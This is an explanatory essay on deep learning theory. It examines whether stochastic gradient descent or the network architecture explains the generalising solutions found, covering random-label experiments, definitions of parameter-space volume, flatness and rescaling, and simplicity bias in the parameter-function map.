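# Which Solutions Stochastic Gradient Descent Finds: Volume, Simplicity and Flatness in Parameter Space

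## Why the choice among fitting networks needs explaining

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These are the weights, which multiply the signals passing between units, and the biases, which shift them. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Modern networks usually have far more parameters than they need to do this, so many different settings match the examples equally well but can produce very different outputs for new inputs. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), usually finds settings that also work well on new inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this is due to the training method or to the way networks are built. On the second view, known as the volume hypothesis, the way networks are built makes good settings occupy far more of the space of possible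 settings than bad ones.

### Parameters, loss and error

The values of a network's weights and biases are the coordinates of a point in parameter space. This space has one dimension for each parameter, and each point in it is one complete network.

The loss is a number that measures how far a network's outputs fall from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. It gives every point of parameter space a height, and training is a search for low ground. Gradient descent begins at a random point, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient), and takes a small step the opposite way. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes the rule as

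θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁)

where θ is the list of parameters, t counts the steps, L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, and η the step size, or learning rate.

Computing the gradient over every example at every step is slow, so SGD estimates it from a small random batch. Each step therefore goes only roughly downhill. For example, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, used a batch size of 128 on a set of 50,000 images. They made 350 passes through the data, each taking about 391 steps, and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 along the way.

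Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. A network generalises when it does about as well on these new examples as on the training examples. An overparameterised network has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data, and an interpolating network fits every training example.

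### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that fitting the training data does little to constrain how a network performs on new data. They trained several ordinary networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (cats, ships, trucks and so on), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Then they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again, with the same step sizes and other settings. The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could memorise them, but they had no relation to the images.

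| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

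Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks in the last column had learned nothing that carries over to new images. Yet they fitted the training set almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels there and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly. The CIFAR10 networks also fitted images of pure noise. When the experimenters corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

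Networks that memorise in this way may still learn something. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) repeated the experiment with data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of each image, which the original runs did not use. It reports that the networks still learned useful features and fitted the random labels only in their last layers.

Fitting arbitrary labels also takes surprisingly few parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on any n distinct examples of d numbers each. Their construction projects the examples onto a line and gives the network one hidden unit per example, which switches on just before that example's position. The first example then activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. One can therefore set the output weights in order, choosing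 each to give its example the right label without changing the outputs for earlier examples. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 photographs, each of 3,072 numbers, the construction needs 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

### Why capacity does not settle the matter

The classical account of generalisation rests on capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the reasoning in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the capacity is small enough for the amount of data, then with high probability training error and test error are close for every model in the class at once, whatever process generates the data. A low training error is then good evidence of a low test error.

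This guarantee is too weak to be useful for the networks in the table. It has to hold for every source of data, including random labels. When the small Inception network was trained on random labels, the gap between its training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points, so no guarantee of this kind can bound that network's gap at much less than 90 points. On the true labels, the gap was about 14 points. The architecture had the same capacity in both runs, so capacity cannot explain the difference.

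SGD with unchanged settings also produced the networks that fit random labels. The "effective" class of networks that SGD can reach therefore has a large capacity, even if it is only a small part of what the architecture can express.

Explicit regularisation is not enough to explain why trained networks do well on new data either. It covers measures that deliberately discourage complicated solutions, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. The small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the test images with weight decay and data augmentation, and still reached 85.75% without either.

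None of this refutes the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, low capacity is the condition for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, and a model can generalise well on a particular source without that guarantee. Some researchers also find these results less strange than their reputation suggests. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces the harmless fitting of noise in simple linear models and argues that decades-old frameworks can explain it. But the paper's own explanation is a "soft" inductive bias, meaning a preference among solutions rather than a ban on some of them, and the capacity of a class doesn't measure such preferences.

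The random-label experiment compares networks that fit different training sets. Liu and colleagues compared networks that fit the same true labels but generalise differently. They trained a ResNet18 network on CIFAR10 with plain SGD, once from an ordinary random start and once from a start prepared by training on random labels. Both runs ended with every true training label correct, but test accuracy was 84.8% from the ordinary start and 56.0% from the prepared one. So some networks fit real data and still generalise poorly, and plain SGD can reach them. When the training included any two of data augmentation, weight decay and momentum (a rule that carries part of each step over into the next), the prepared start no longer hurt test accuracy. This suggests that regularisation matters more than the 3-point difference in the earlier experiment would indicate. From an ordinary start, though,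 plain SGD avoided the poorly generalising networks without these additions.

### Architecture, optimiser and data

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure favor one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. An example much simpler than a neural network shows where such a preference can come from.

Suppose someone measures ten points that lie exactly on a straight line, with height 1 at x = 1, height 2 at x = 2, and so on up to 10. To predict the height at x = 11, she fits a polynomial with eleven coefficients: a constant term and the multipliers of x, x² and so on up to x¹⁰. Ten points leave one degree of freedom over, and every curve of the form

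x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)⋯(x − 10)

passes through all ten, because the product is zero at each of them. At x = 11 the product is 3,628,800. With c = 0 the prediction is 11, with c = 0.001 it is about 3,640, and with c = −0.001 about −3,618. Training error is zero every time.

We can see which of these curves the set-up favours without any training. We draw the eleven coefficients at random, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only the curves that pass extremely close to the ten points. These curves predict roughly 11.1 at x = 11, give or take 0.2. The range is narrow because even a small c makes some of the coefficients enormous (one of them is c times nearly 13 million), and the normal distribution hardly ever produces enormous coefficients. This preference is architectural bias, which *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg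 and Hein, 2024) defines for neural networks as the part of the inductive bias that remains when parameters are drawn at random instead of trained.

Optimiser bias, which much of the literature calls implicit bias, is the part that comes from the training algorithm. A polynomial is linear in its coefficients, and Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models, if SGD starts from zero and fits the data, it ends at the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Here that curve also predicts about 11.1, so random drawing and training give about the same prediction.

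The two biases need not agree. The same family of curves can also be written as an ordinary polynomial up to x⁹ plus c times the product above, where c is a separate parameter. A random draw now gives c a typical size of 1, so the fitting curves spread over millions at x = 11. Gradient descent from zero, however, predicts exactly 11, because c doesn't affect the loss at the ten points, so its gradient is zero and it stays at zero. The data and the set of possible curves are the same as before, so the relation between the two biases has changed only because the parameters describe the curves differently.

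Data is the third influence. The training examples determine which settings fit, and the process that generated them determines whether the favoured fit predicts well. A preference for nearly straight curves helps only if the eleventh point also lies near the line. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a "simplicity bias" is not a full explanation, because calling the favoured networks simple does not show why simple networks should predict well. The amount of data also matters. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared SGD with random draws in small networks whose weights take only two values. In one of these networks, on images of handwritten digits, SGD's lead in test accuracy shrank from about 27 percentage points with 30 training examples to about 7 with 600.

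### Two questions

Which fitting solutions take up more of parameter space is a separate question from whether SGD finds solutions in proportion to the space they take up or something else steers it. In the second version of the polynomial, wild curves take up almost all of the space, yet gradient descent still ends at the straight line. Whether real networks behave more like the first version or the second is an empirical question.

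The answers affect what engineers should build. If most of the preference for good solutions comes from the architecture, engineers should improve the architecture, and any training method that fits the data should do about equally well. If much of it comes from the optimiser, then choosing an optimiser means choosing among kinds of solution. Pascanu and colleagues (2025) take this second view in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They urge researchers to design optimisers for the properties they want in the solution, instead of following the usual practice of judging optimisers by speed. The answers also affect what anyone can predict about a model from a description of its training, and some arguments about the goals a trained AI system is likely to have depend on such predictions. Test scores do not always show which function a model has learned. *Same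 Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial time series, where the signal is weak, different optimisers can produce different functions even when their test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

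## What it means for a region of parameter space to be large

Researchers who say that good solutions take up more of parameter space than bad ones often measure different things. At least five quantities go by names such as "size", "volume" and "width", and a type of solution can rank high on one and low on another. A claim that good solutions are "large" is therefore hard to check until we know which quantity it refers to.

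### Five quantities

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Function volume | The share of parameter space, under a stated probability distribution, whose networks compute one given function |
| Total volume at a given test accuracy | The share taken up by all networks that fit the training data and reach that accuracy on new data, wherever they lie |
| Local volume | The size of the region around one trained network in which behaviour or loss stays within a threshold |
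| Basin of attraction | The set of starting points from which training ends in a given region |
| Flatness | How slowly the loss rises around one point |

Function volume and total volume both include networks from all over parameter space. Total volume is the sum of the function volumes of every function that fits the training data and reaches the stated test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues write it as g(A, Q), the number of parameter settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. They can count settings because every weight in their networks is either −1 or 1, so a network with N weights has exactly 2ᴺ settings.

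Local volume is the size of a region around a single trained network, which Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call the anchor in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They take the largest region in which a cost stays below a threshold and every point can be reached from the anchor in a straight line without leaving the region. The cost can be the loss or the KL divergence from the anchor, which measures how far another network's output probabilities differ from the anchor's. A network that has the same low loss as the anchor but makes different mistakes can lie inside the loss region but outside the KL region.

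Either region covers only a small part of the volume of the function that the anchor computes. For example, a layer of 100 hidden units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings, and reordering the units along with their weights doesn't change any output. If the units all differ, each ordering is a different point in parameter space, and most of these points lie far from the anchor.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches a given low-loss region, so it depends on the training algorithm, and many of the networks in it fit the data badly. Papers often use "basin" both for this set and for the low-loss region itself. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) measured the region around a trained network where the loss stays below 0.1, and inferred from its size how likely an optimiser is to land in the surrounding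 basin of attraction. That inference needs a separate argument, because a small low-loss region can have a large basin of attraction.

Flatness describes the shape of the loss near one point. Researchers usually measure it with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of parameters. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Sharpness is the largest of these curvatures, and a flat minimum has low sharpness.

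### A model with two weights

These quantities differ in a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is f(x) = abx. Suppose the target is the line y = x and the loss is (ab − 1)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 then has zero loss and computes the same function, f(x) = x.

At any point on this curve, the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 in the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change, and 2(a² + b²) in the direction perpendicular to it. Sharpness is therefore 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks give the same output for every input and so have the same test error on any data.

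Next, suppose we accept any network whose slope ab is within 0.1 of the target. The accepted points form two strips, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The strips get thinner as they move away from the centre but never end. Inside a square from −M to M in both directions, their combined area is about 0.8 ln M, which grows without limit as M increases. It is 1.8 for M = 10, 3.7 for M = 100 and 11 for M = 1,000,000. The same happens for a line with slope 2 or 10. Measured by plain area, each of these functions has infinite volume, so we can't say that one has more than another.

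A probability distribution over the parameters solves this problem because its total probability is 1. The natural candidate is the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights, often a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Scherlis and Belrose chose it partly because they found infinite volumes in real networks. Several pixels in their test images of handwritten digits were never used, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the outputs.

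But the answer now depends on the distribution. If we draw a and b from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 2.7% of draws have a slope within 0.1 of 1, and about one in a million has a slope within 0.1 of 10, so slope 1 has roughly 24,000 times the volume of slope 10. If the standard deviation is 10, the figures are 0.30% and 0.15%, so slope 1 has only about twice the volume. Changing coordinates can have an even greater effect, as the two ways of writing the polynomial in the previous section showed.

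Measuring regions by their basins of attraction gives yet another result. When gradient descent takes very small steps in the two-weight model, a² − b² stays constant, so we can work out where each starting point leads. If we draw weights with standard deviation 1 and keep only the networks that fit, about 56% of them lie along the flatter part of the curve ab = 1, where sharpness is below 5. If we instead train from every draw, about 71% end there. Gradient descent therefore reaches the flatter part more often than we would predict from its volume alone.

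### Rescaling the layers of a network

The step from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) has a counterpart in most practical networks. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used it in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue against explaining generalisation by flatness. They studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive signals on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α. So multiplying all the weights of one layer by α and dividing all the weights of the next by α leaves every output of the network unchanged.

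However, this rescaling divides the curvatures that involve only the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies those that involve only the second layer's weights by α². A small enough α therefore makes any positive curvature in the first layer arbitrarily large, and a large enough α does the same for the second layer. Dinh and colleagues concluded that every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has arbitrarily sharp copies that compute the same function. Given one network that generalises well and another that generalises badly, there is thus a copy of the first that is sharper than the second. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many of the Hessian's eigenvalues large at once.

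Two other measures of flatness have a similar problem. One is the greatest rise in the loss within a small ball around the minimum. If we shrink the first layer until its weights are smaller than the ball's radius, the ball contains a network whose first layer is zero. That network gives the same output for every input, so its loss is at least as high as that of the best constant guess.

The other measure is the plain volume of the connected region in which the loss stays within some margin of its minimum. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. Their proof starts with a small box of low-loss networks around the minimum. If the two layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, rescaling multiplies the volume of the box by α^(n₁ − n₂). When the layers differ in size, we can make the rescaled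 box as large as we like. When they are the same size, the box keeps its volume, but we can choose infinitely many values of α whose boxes do not overlap. The total volume is infinite in both cases, so all minima are equally flat by this measure.

The argument has limits. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that rescaling can make a flat minimum sharp but cannot make every sharp minimum arbitrarily flat, because it leaves the ratios between curvatures within a layer unchanged. In the two-weight model, sharpness on the curve never falls below 4. So one could try to compare networks by the lowest sharpness each can reach through rescaling. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual neurons, not just whole layers, also changes measures of flatness, and it describes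 the general problem as unsolved. Allowing any choice of coordinates makes the problem harder, since a change of coordinates can turn sharp minima into flat ones and vice versa.

More recently, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, proposed measuring curvature relative to how fast the network's predictions change. They multiply the Hessian by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to each parameter. They prove that smooth changes of parameters that preserve the function leave the resulting sharpness unchanged. The proof assumes that the matrix has an inverse, but in the two-weight model it has none, because moving along the curve ab = 1 does not change the predictions. Rescaling layers creates such directions in ReLU networks generally. In their experiments,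 Ahmed and colleagues used a simplified version of the matrix that avoids this difficulty, but they acknowledge that its invariance is only approximate.

The rescaling argument undermines flatness more than the other four quantities. It does not affect function volume or total volume under a probability distribution, because both already include every rescaled copy. The same is true of the basin of attraction of a whole function, if we count the starting points that lead to any of its copies.

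Rescaling leaves local volume unchanged only in some cases. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) analyzed a model equivalent to the one with two weights. They found that the area reachable from a fitting point by straight lines that stay inside the strip is the same everywhere on the curve. For a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives an area of about 0.24 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). They left open whether this holds in higher dimensions, but the proof by Dinh and colleagues implies that it usually does not. Rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines, so it multiplies this kind of local volume by the same power of α as the volume of the box. The local volume therefore stays constant only if the two layers have the same number of weights.

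In real networks the difference can be enormous. Pakman and colleagues used one network with a layer of 75,264 weights followed by a layer of 640. If those weights could take any value, multiplying the larger layer's weights by 1.01 and dividing the smaller layer's by 1.01 would multiply the plain local volume by about 10³²² without changing any output. Fan and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring distances relative to the size of the weights in each part of the network.

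A normal distribution keeps local volume finite, but it still gives different copies different volumes. In the two-weight model with standard deviation 1, the region around (10, 0.1) has roughly a millionth of the volume of the region around (1, 1), because the distribution hardly ever produces a weight near 10. Local volume therefore describes a particular setting of the weights, and only indirectly the function those weights compute.

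### Size in a million dimensions

Pictures of loss landscapes show two or three dimensions, so they give a poor idea of volume in a space with a million. If one region extends 1% further than another in every direction, the two would look the same in a two-dimensional picture. But the larger region would have about 1.1 times the volume of the other in ten dimensions, and about 10⁴³²¹ times the volume in a million.

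Huang and colleagues found a gap of this kind in trained networks. They trained a ResNet-18 network on photographs of house numbers in two ways, once normally and once with an added loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the first and 28.2% for the second. In plots of the loss, the difference in width between good and bad minima did not look dramatic, yet they estimated that the low-loss regions around good minima had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. In a network with 269,722 parameters, the size of the ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR10, a region needs only about 9% more radius in every direction to have that much more volume.

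High dimensions also weaken the link between volume and sharpness, because volume depends on the width of a minimum in every direction, while sharpness depends only on the curvature in the steepest one. Suppose the loss around two minima rises like a bowl in a million directions. The first bowl is ten times narrower than the second in 1,000 of these directions and 1% wider in the other 999,000. A bowl that is ten times narrower has 100 times the curvature, so if the second bowl is equally curved in all directions, the first minimum is about 100 times as sharp. But its volume is about 10³³¹⁷ times as large.

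Almost all the volume of a ball in a million dimensions lies in a thin shell at its edge. If we shrink the ball to 99% of its radius, it keeps only about one part in 10⁴³⁶⁵ of its original volume. Likewise, when researchers measure the volume around a trained network up to a loss of 0.1, most of the networks they count have a loss close to 0.1, while the trained network may have a loss near zero. The learning coefficient describes how the volume changes as the loss threshold falls.

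### One large region or many small ones

Even an exact measurement of one region's volume would not give us the total volume, which also depends on how many regions there are. Suppose the fitting networks with 60% test accuracy form a single region that takes up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of parameter space, and those with 90% test accuracy form 10³⁰ separate regions of 10⁻¹²⁰ each. Each 90% region is 10²⁰ times smaller than the 60% region, but together the 90% regions take up 10⁻⁹⁰ of the space, which is ten billion times as much. Someone who compared single regions would conclude that volume favours the 60% networks, even though a fitting network drawn at random would almost always have 90% test accuracy.

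Fan and colleagues use this possibility to interpret some of their results. They trained networks on different amounts of data and compared the low-loss regions around them, using the loss on the smaller data set. On images, the network trained on the smaller set always had a larger region than networks trained on more data, as expected under the hypothesis that training favours large regions. But in classifying points on a spiral and in arithmetic modulo 97, its region was sometimes smaller once the data set was large enough. They respond that the hypothesis concerns total volume, and that there may be many small regions of the kind that training found.

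Their evidence for this is indirect, since they did not count the regions. In these two tasks the volumes differed about as much between random starts as between amounts of data, which suggests that no kind of region was much larger than the others. The reply also implies that finding a trained network in a large region is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems, because smaller regions could make up for their size by being far more numerous.

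### Which volume the volume hypothesis refers to

Pakman and colleagues state the volume hypothesis in terms of total volume. They hold that, among networks with zero training error, those with low test error take up a large volume. They contrast this with the definitions used by Scherlis and Belrose and by Fan and colleagues, which focus on the volumes of individual regions with low training error. The groups differ more clearly in what they measure than in what they claim, because Fan and colleagues also appeal to total volume when individual regions turn out small.

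*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that networks still generalise when one replaces gradient descent with Guess and Check, which means drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data. This is close to the definition by total volume, because the probability that Guess and Check returns a network with a certain test accuracy equals the share of the fitting volume occupied by networks with that accuracy, measured under the distribution from which one draws the weights.

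Scherlis and Belrose's basin volume hypothesis holds that training ends in each low-loss region with probability proportional to the region's share of the starting distribution. This is separate from the claim about total volume, and explaining SGD's success by volume requires both.

### Is the hypothesis tautological or ill-defined?

Pakman and colleagues doubt that volume can serve as a basic explanation, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation. Their reason is that a training set alone does not determine whether a network generalises well, because this also depends on the data the network is given later. They see the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of an architecture to give more of parameter space to simple functions.

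For Guess and Check, the charge of tautology is fair. Random draws generalise well when most of the fitting volume generalises well, and these are two descriptions of one fact. For SGD the charge does not hold. Scherlis and Belrose compare two low-loss regions, A and B, and split the odds that training ends in one rather than the other into two factors:

P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (mean density in A / mean density in B)

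A region's volume here means its share of the starting distribution. Density means how much more likely training has made a parameter setting than it was at the start. The equation is true by definition, but the hypothesis adds that the volume ratio matters more than the density ratio, which can be false.

In the two-weight model, let A be the part of the fitting strips where sharpness is below 5 and let B be the rest. A has 56% of the fitting volume, so the volume ratio is about 1.3. Training ends in A 71% of the time, so the odds are about 2.4 and the density ratio must be about 1.9. The density ratio contributes more to the odds than the volume ratio does, so the hypothesis is false for this pair of regions. Since all the networks on the curve compute the same function, the example is not evidence about generalisation. It does show that the hypothesis can be false and is therefore not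 a tautology.

One can answer the objection that the hypothesis is ill-defined by stating a distribution over parameters, a threshold for fitting the training data, and the data on which to test. In their experiments, Pakman and colleagues count every setting of the two-valued weights equally, require zero training errors and use a fixed set of test images, so their total volumes are well defined. But their result then depends on the task as well as the architecture. Changing the correct labels of all the test images would make the good networks bad without changing any network's volume.

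Even if volume explains which solutions are found, the differences in volume may themselves need explaining. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) raised this issue about basins of attraction. Earlier researchers had conjectured that good solutions have much larger basins than bad ones, which would make them easier to find. The paper argued that one would still have to explain why basin sizes differ so much, and it looked for the answer in simplicity.

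Another reason Pakman and colleagues prefer simplicity bias is that they can define it without mentioning test data. This is a real advantage over total volume. But simplicity bias is a claim about function volumes, which depend on how the parameters are distributed. When the standard deviation of the weights went from 1 to 10, the advantage of slope 1 over slope 10 fell from a factor of 24,000 to 2. Anyone who claims that simple functions take up more of parameter space therefore has to specify the distribution of the parameters.

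## Do simple functions occupy more parameter space?

In the small networks that researchers have sampled most thoroughly, the functions with the largest volumes are simple, but a simple function can also have a very small volume. The strength of the bias towards simple functions depends on the network's design, and some networks have no such bias.

### From random weights to functions

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's weights and biases the function the network computes. Some functions correspond to far more settings than others, so they come up much more often when settings are sampled uniformly.

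A single artificial neuron is enough to show this. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. There are four possible inputs and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the functions have these shares:

| Function | How many such functions | Share of draws, each |
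|---|---|---|
| Always 1, or always 0 | 2 | 27.7% |
| Copy one input, or its opposite | 4 | 4.8% |
| OR (at least one input is 1), or its opposite | 2 | 4.2% |
| One particular input is 1 and the other 0, or the opposite | 4 | 3.5% |
| AND (both inputs are 1), or its opposite | 2 | 1.5% |
| XOR (exactly one input is 1), or its opposite | 2 | 0% |

If all 16 functions were equally likely, each would make up 6.25% of the draws. The two constant functions together make up more than half because b is often large enough that the weights can't change the output. XOR has no volume here because a single neuron can't compute it, although a network with a hidden layer can.

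Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis did the same kind of experiment with a full network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and one output. There are 128 possible input combinations, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such lists. The network can express almost all of them. In a sample of ten billion random draws, some functions came up many times. If every function had the same volume, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats.

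The function ranked r-th by how often it appeared had a share of the draws close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common function accounts for about one draw in 89. This formula has no adjustable constants. If it holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their volumes span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can show only about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest is extrapolation. Replacing the normal distribution of weights with a uniform one, or changing its width, made very little difference.

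Valle-Pérez and his co-authors measured simplicity using Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a file compression method that scans a string from left to right and records each pattern that has not appeared before. A repetitive string needs few records, so it has low complexity. The researchers applied this measure to each function's list of 128 outputs and found that all the high-probability functions had low complexity.

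They also tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR10 images. Any particular labelling of all the images is far too improbable to measure by counting how often random networks produce it, so they estimated the probabilities with a formula that is exact for infinitely wide networks. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around the images. Among the labellings that 250 random networks produced, the more probable ones were again simpler.

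### Why large volume implies simplicity

We should expect this pattern in general, because a function with a large volume takes few bits to specify once the network has been described. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. One way to specify a function is to describe the network and then give the function's place in a list of all the network's functions, ordered from largest volume to smallest. If a function has a share P(f) of the volume, at most 1/P(f) functions can have a share at least as large, because the shares add up to 1. Its place in the list therefore takes at most about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to write down. A function that appears once in a million random draws of the parameters needs only about 20 bits beyond the description of the network, whereas most lists of 128 zeros and ones cannot be described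 in much less than 128 bits.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice researchers replace it with an estimate such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. The bound then takes the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is now the estimate, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. Each extra 1/a bits of complexity halves the largest volume that a function can have.

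The bound is useful only if the network's description is short compared with those of the functions. Ordinary architectures take little space to describe, but a designer could wire a long random list into a network so that most weight settings reproduce it. The list would then occupy a large volume of parameter space despite its complexity.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't prove that a network favours simple functions. The bound would still hold if every function had the same volume, 2⁻¹²⁸. It only limits the form a preference can take, so experiments have to show that the preference exists.

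The bound also implies only that a function with a large volume is simple, not that a simple function has a large volume. In the table above, AND and OR are about equally easy to describe, yet OR has almost three times the volume.

A stronger result holds for general-purpose computers. As *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) explains, Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that when such a computer runs random bits as its program, simple outputs must have high probability. Simple outputs have short programs, and a short string of bits has a good chance of coming up at random. There is no such guarantee for a neural network, because a short program for a function is not a setting of the network's weights.

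Simple outputs with low probability are common in systems of this kind. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) found that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, which random draws rarely produce. For a network, this suggests that some simple functions need weights with a special regularity. Together, these functions can't take up much of the space, because there are few simple functions. A function drawn at random therefore usually lies fairly close to the bound, but we can infer little from this about the volume of any particular simple function we might want a network to learn.

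### Weakening the preference

Even if the functions with large volumes are simple, this may not be why networks generalise. To test this, we need to vary the preference for simple functions and see whether test error changes with it. That is difficult with ReLU networks, because making their weights larger hardly changes the volumes of their functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) instead used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. When its weights are large, a deep tanh network enters a "chaotic" regime in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can easily get different outputs.

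Their network had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven inputs as before. As they raised the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8, the preference for simple functions weakened. They then trained networks with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until every training answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. For each target function, they trained from 1,000 random starts.

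When the target was simple, the networks with standard deviation 8 made many more test errors than those with standard deviation 1. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. The networks with standard deviation 1 usually found functions simpler than the target, while those with standard deviation 8 usually found more complex ones. Mingard and colleagues also considered a learner that chooses with equal probability among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data. It did no better than guessing on any target.

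Yet even with standard deviation 8, a random draw was far more likely to produce a given simple function than a given complex one. The simplest functions had about 10²⁵ times the average volume. This wasn't enough to make simple functions common among the draws, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's volume is proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is close to what Mingard and colleagues found with standard deviation 1.

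If the preference is slightly weaker, so that volume is proportional to 2^(−0.8K), a single function of complexity 20 has about 10²⁴ times the volume of one of complexity 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 120, so together they have about a million times the volume of those of complexity 20. A network can therefore be far more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, and still almost always compute a complex function.

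Mingard and colleagues also limited the complexity of the functions each learner could use. The learner that chooses evenly did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error rose steadily as they raised the limit further. Raising the limit hardly affected the network with standard deviation 1, which could express the extra functions but rarely produced them.

They saw a similar pattern on images. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR10 images generalised worse with larger starting weights or more layers. When the experimenters corrupted some of the digit labels, which made the target more complex, the advantage of smaller starting weights shrank.

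Larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, so these experiments do not fully isolate the effect of volume. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training from randomly drawn networks. They multiplied the share of these networks at each level of complexity by an estimate of how likely the best functions at that level were to fit the training data. The prediction matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both small and large weights. This makes it less likely that larger weights had their effect mainly by changing training.

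### Which parts of a network matter

In the experiments on tanh networks, the size of the weights controlled the preference. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for other influences by building many kinds of network and giving them random weights. Most of their networks had two inputs, so the outputs over a grid of inputs formed a picture. They measured the complexity of each picture by its average frequency when written as a sum of waves, its average order when written as a sum of polynomials, and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

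| Feature of the network | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Keep complexity low at any depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine units | Complexity rises sharply with depth and weight size |
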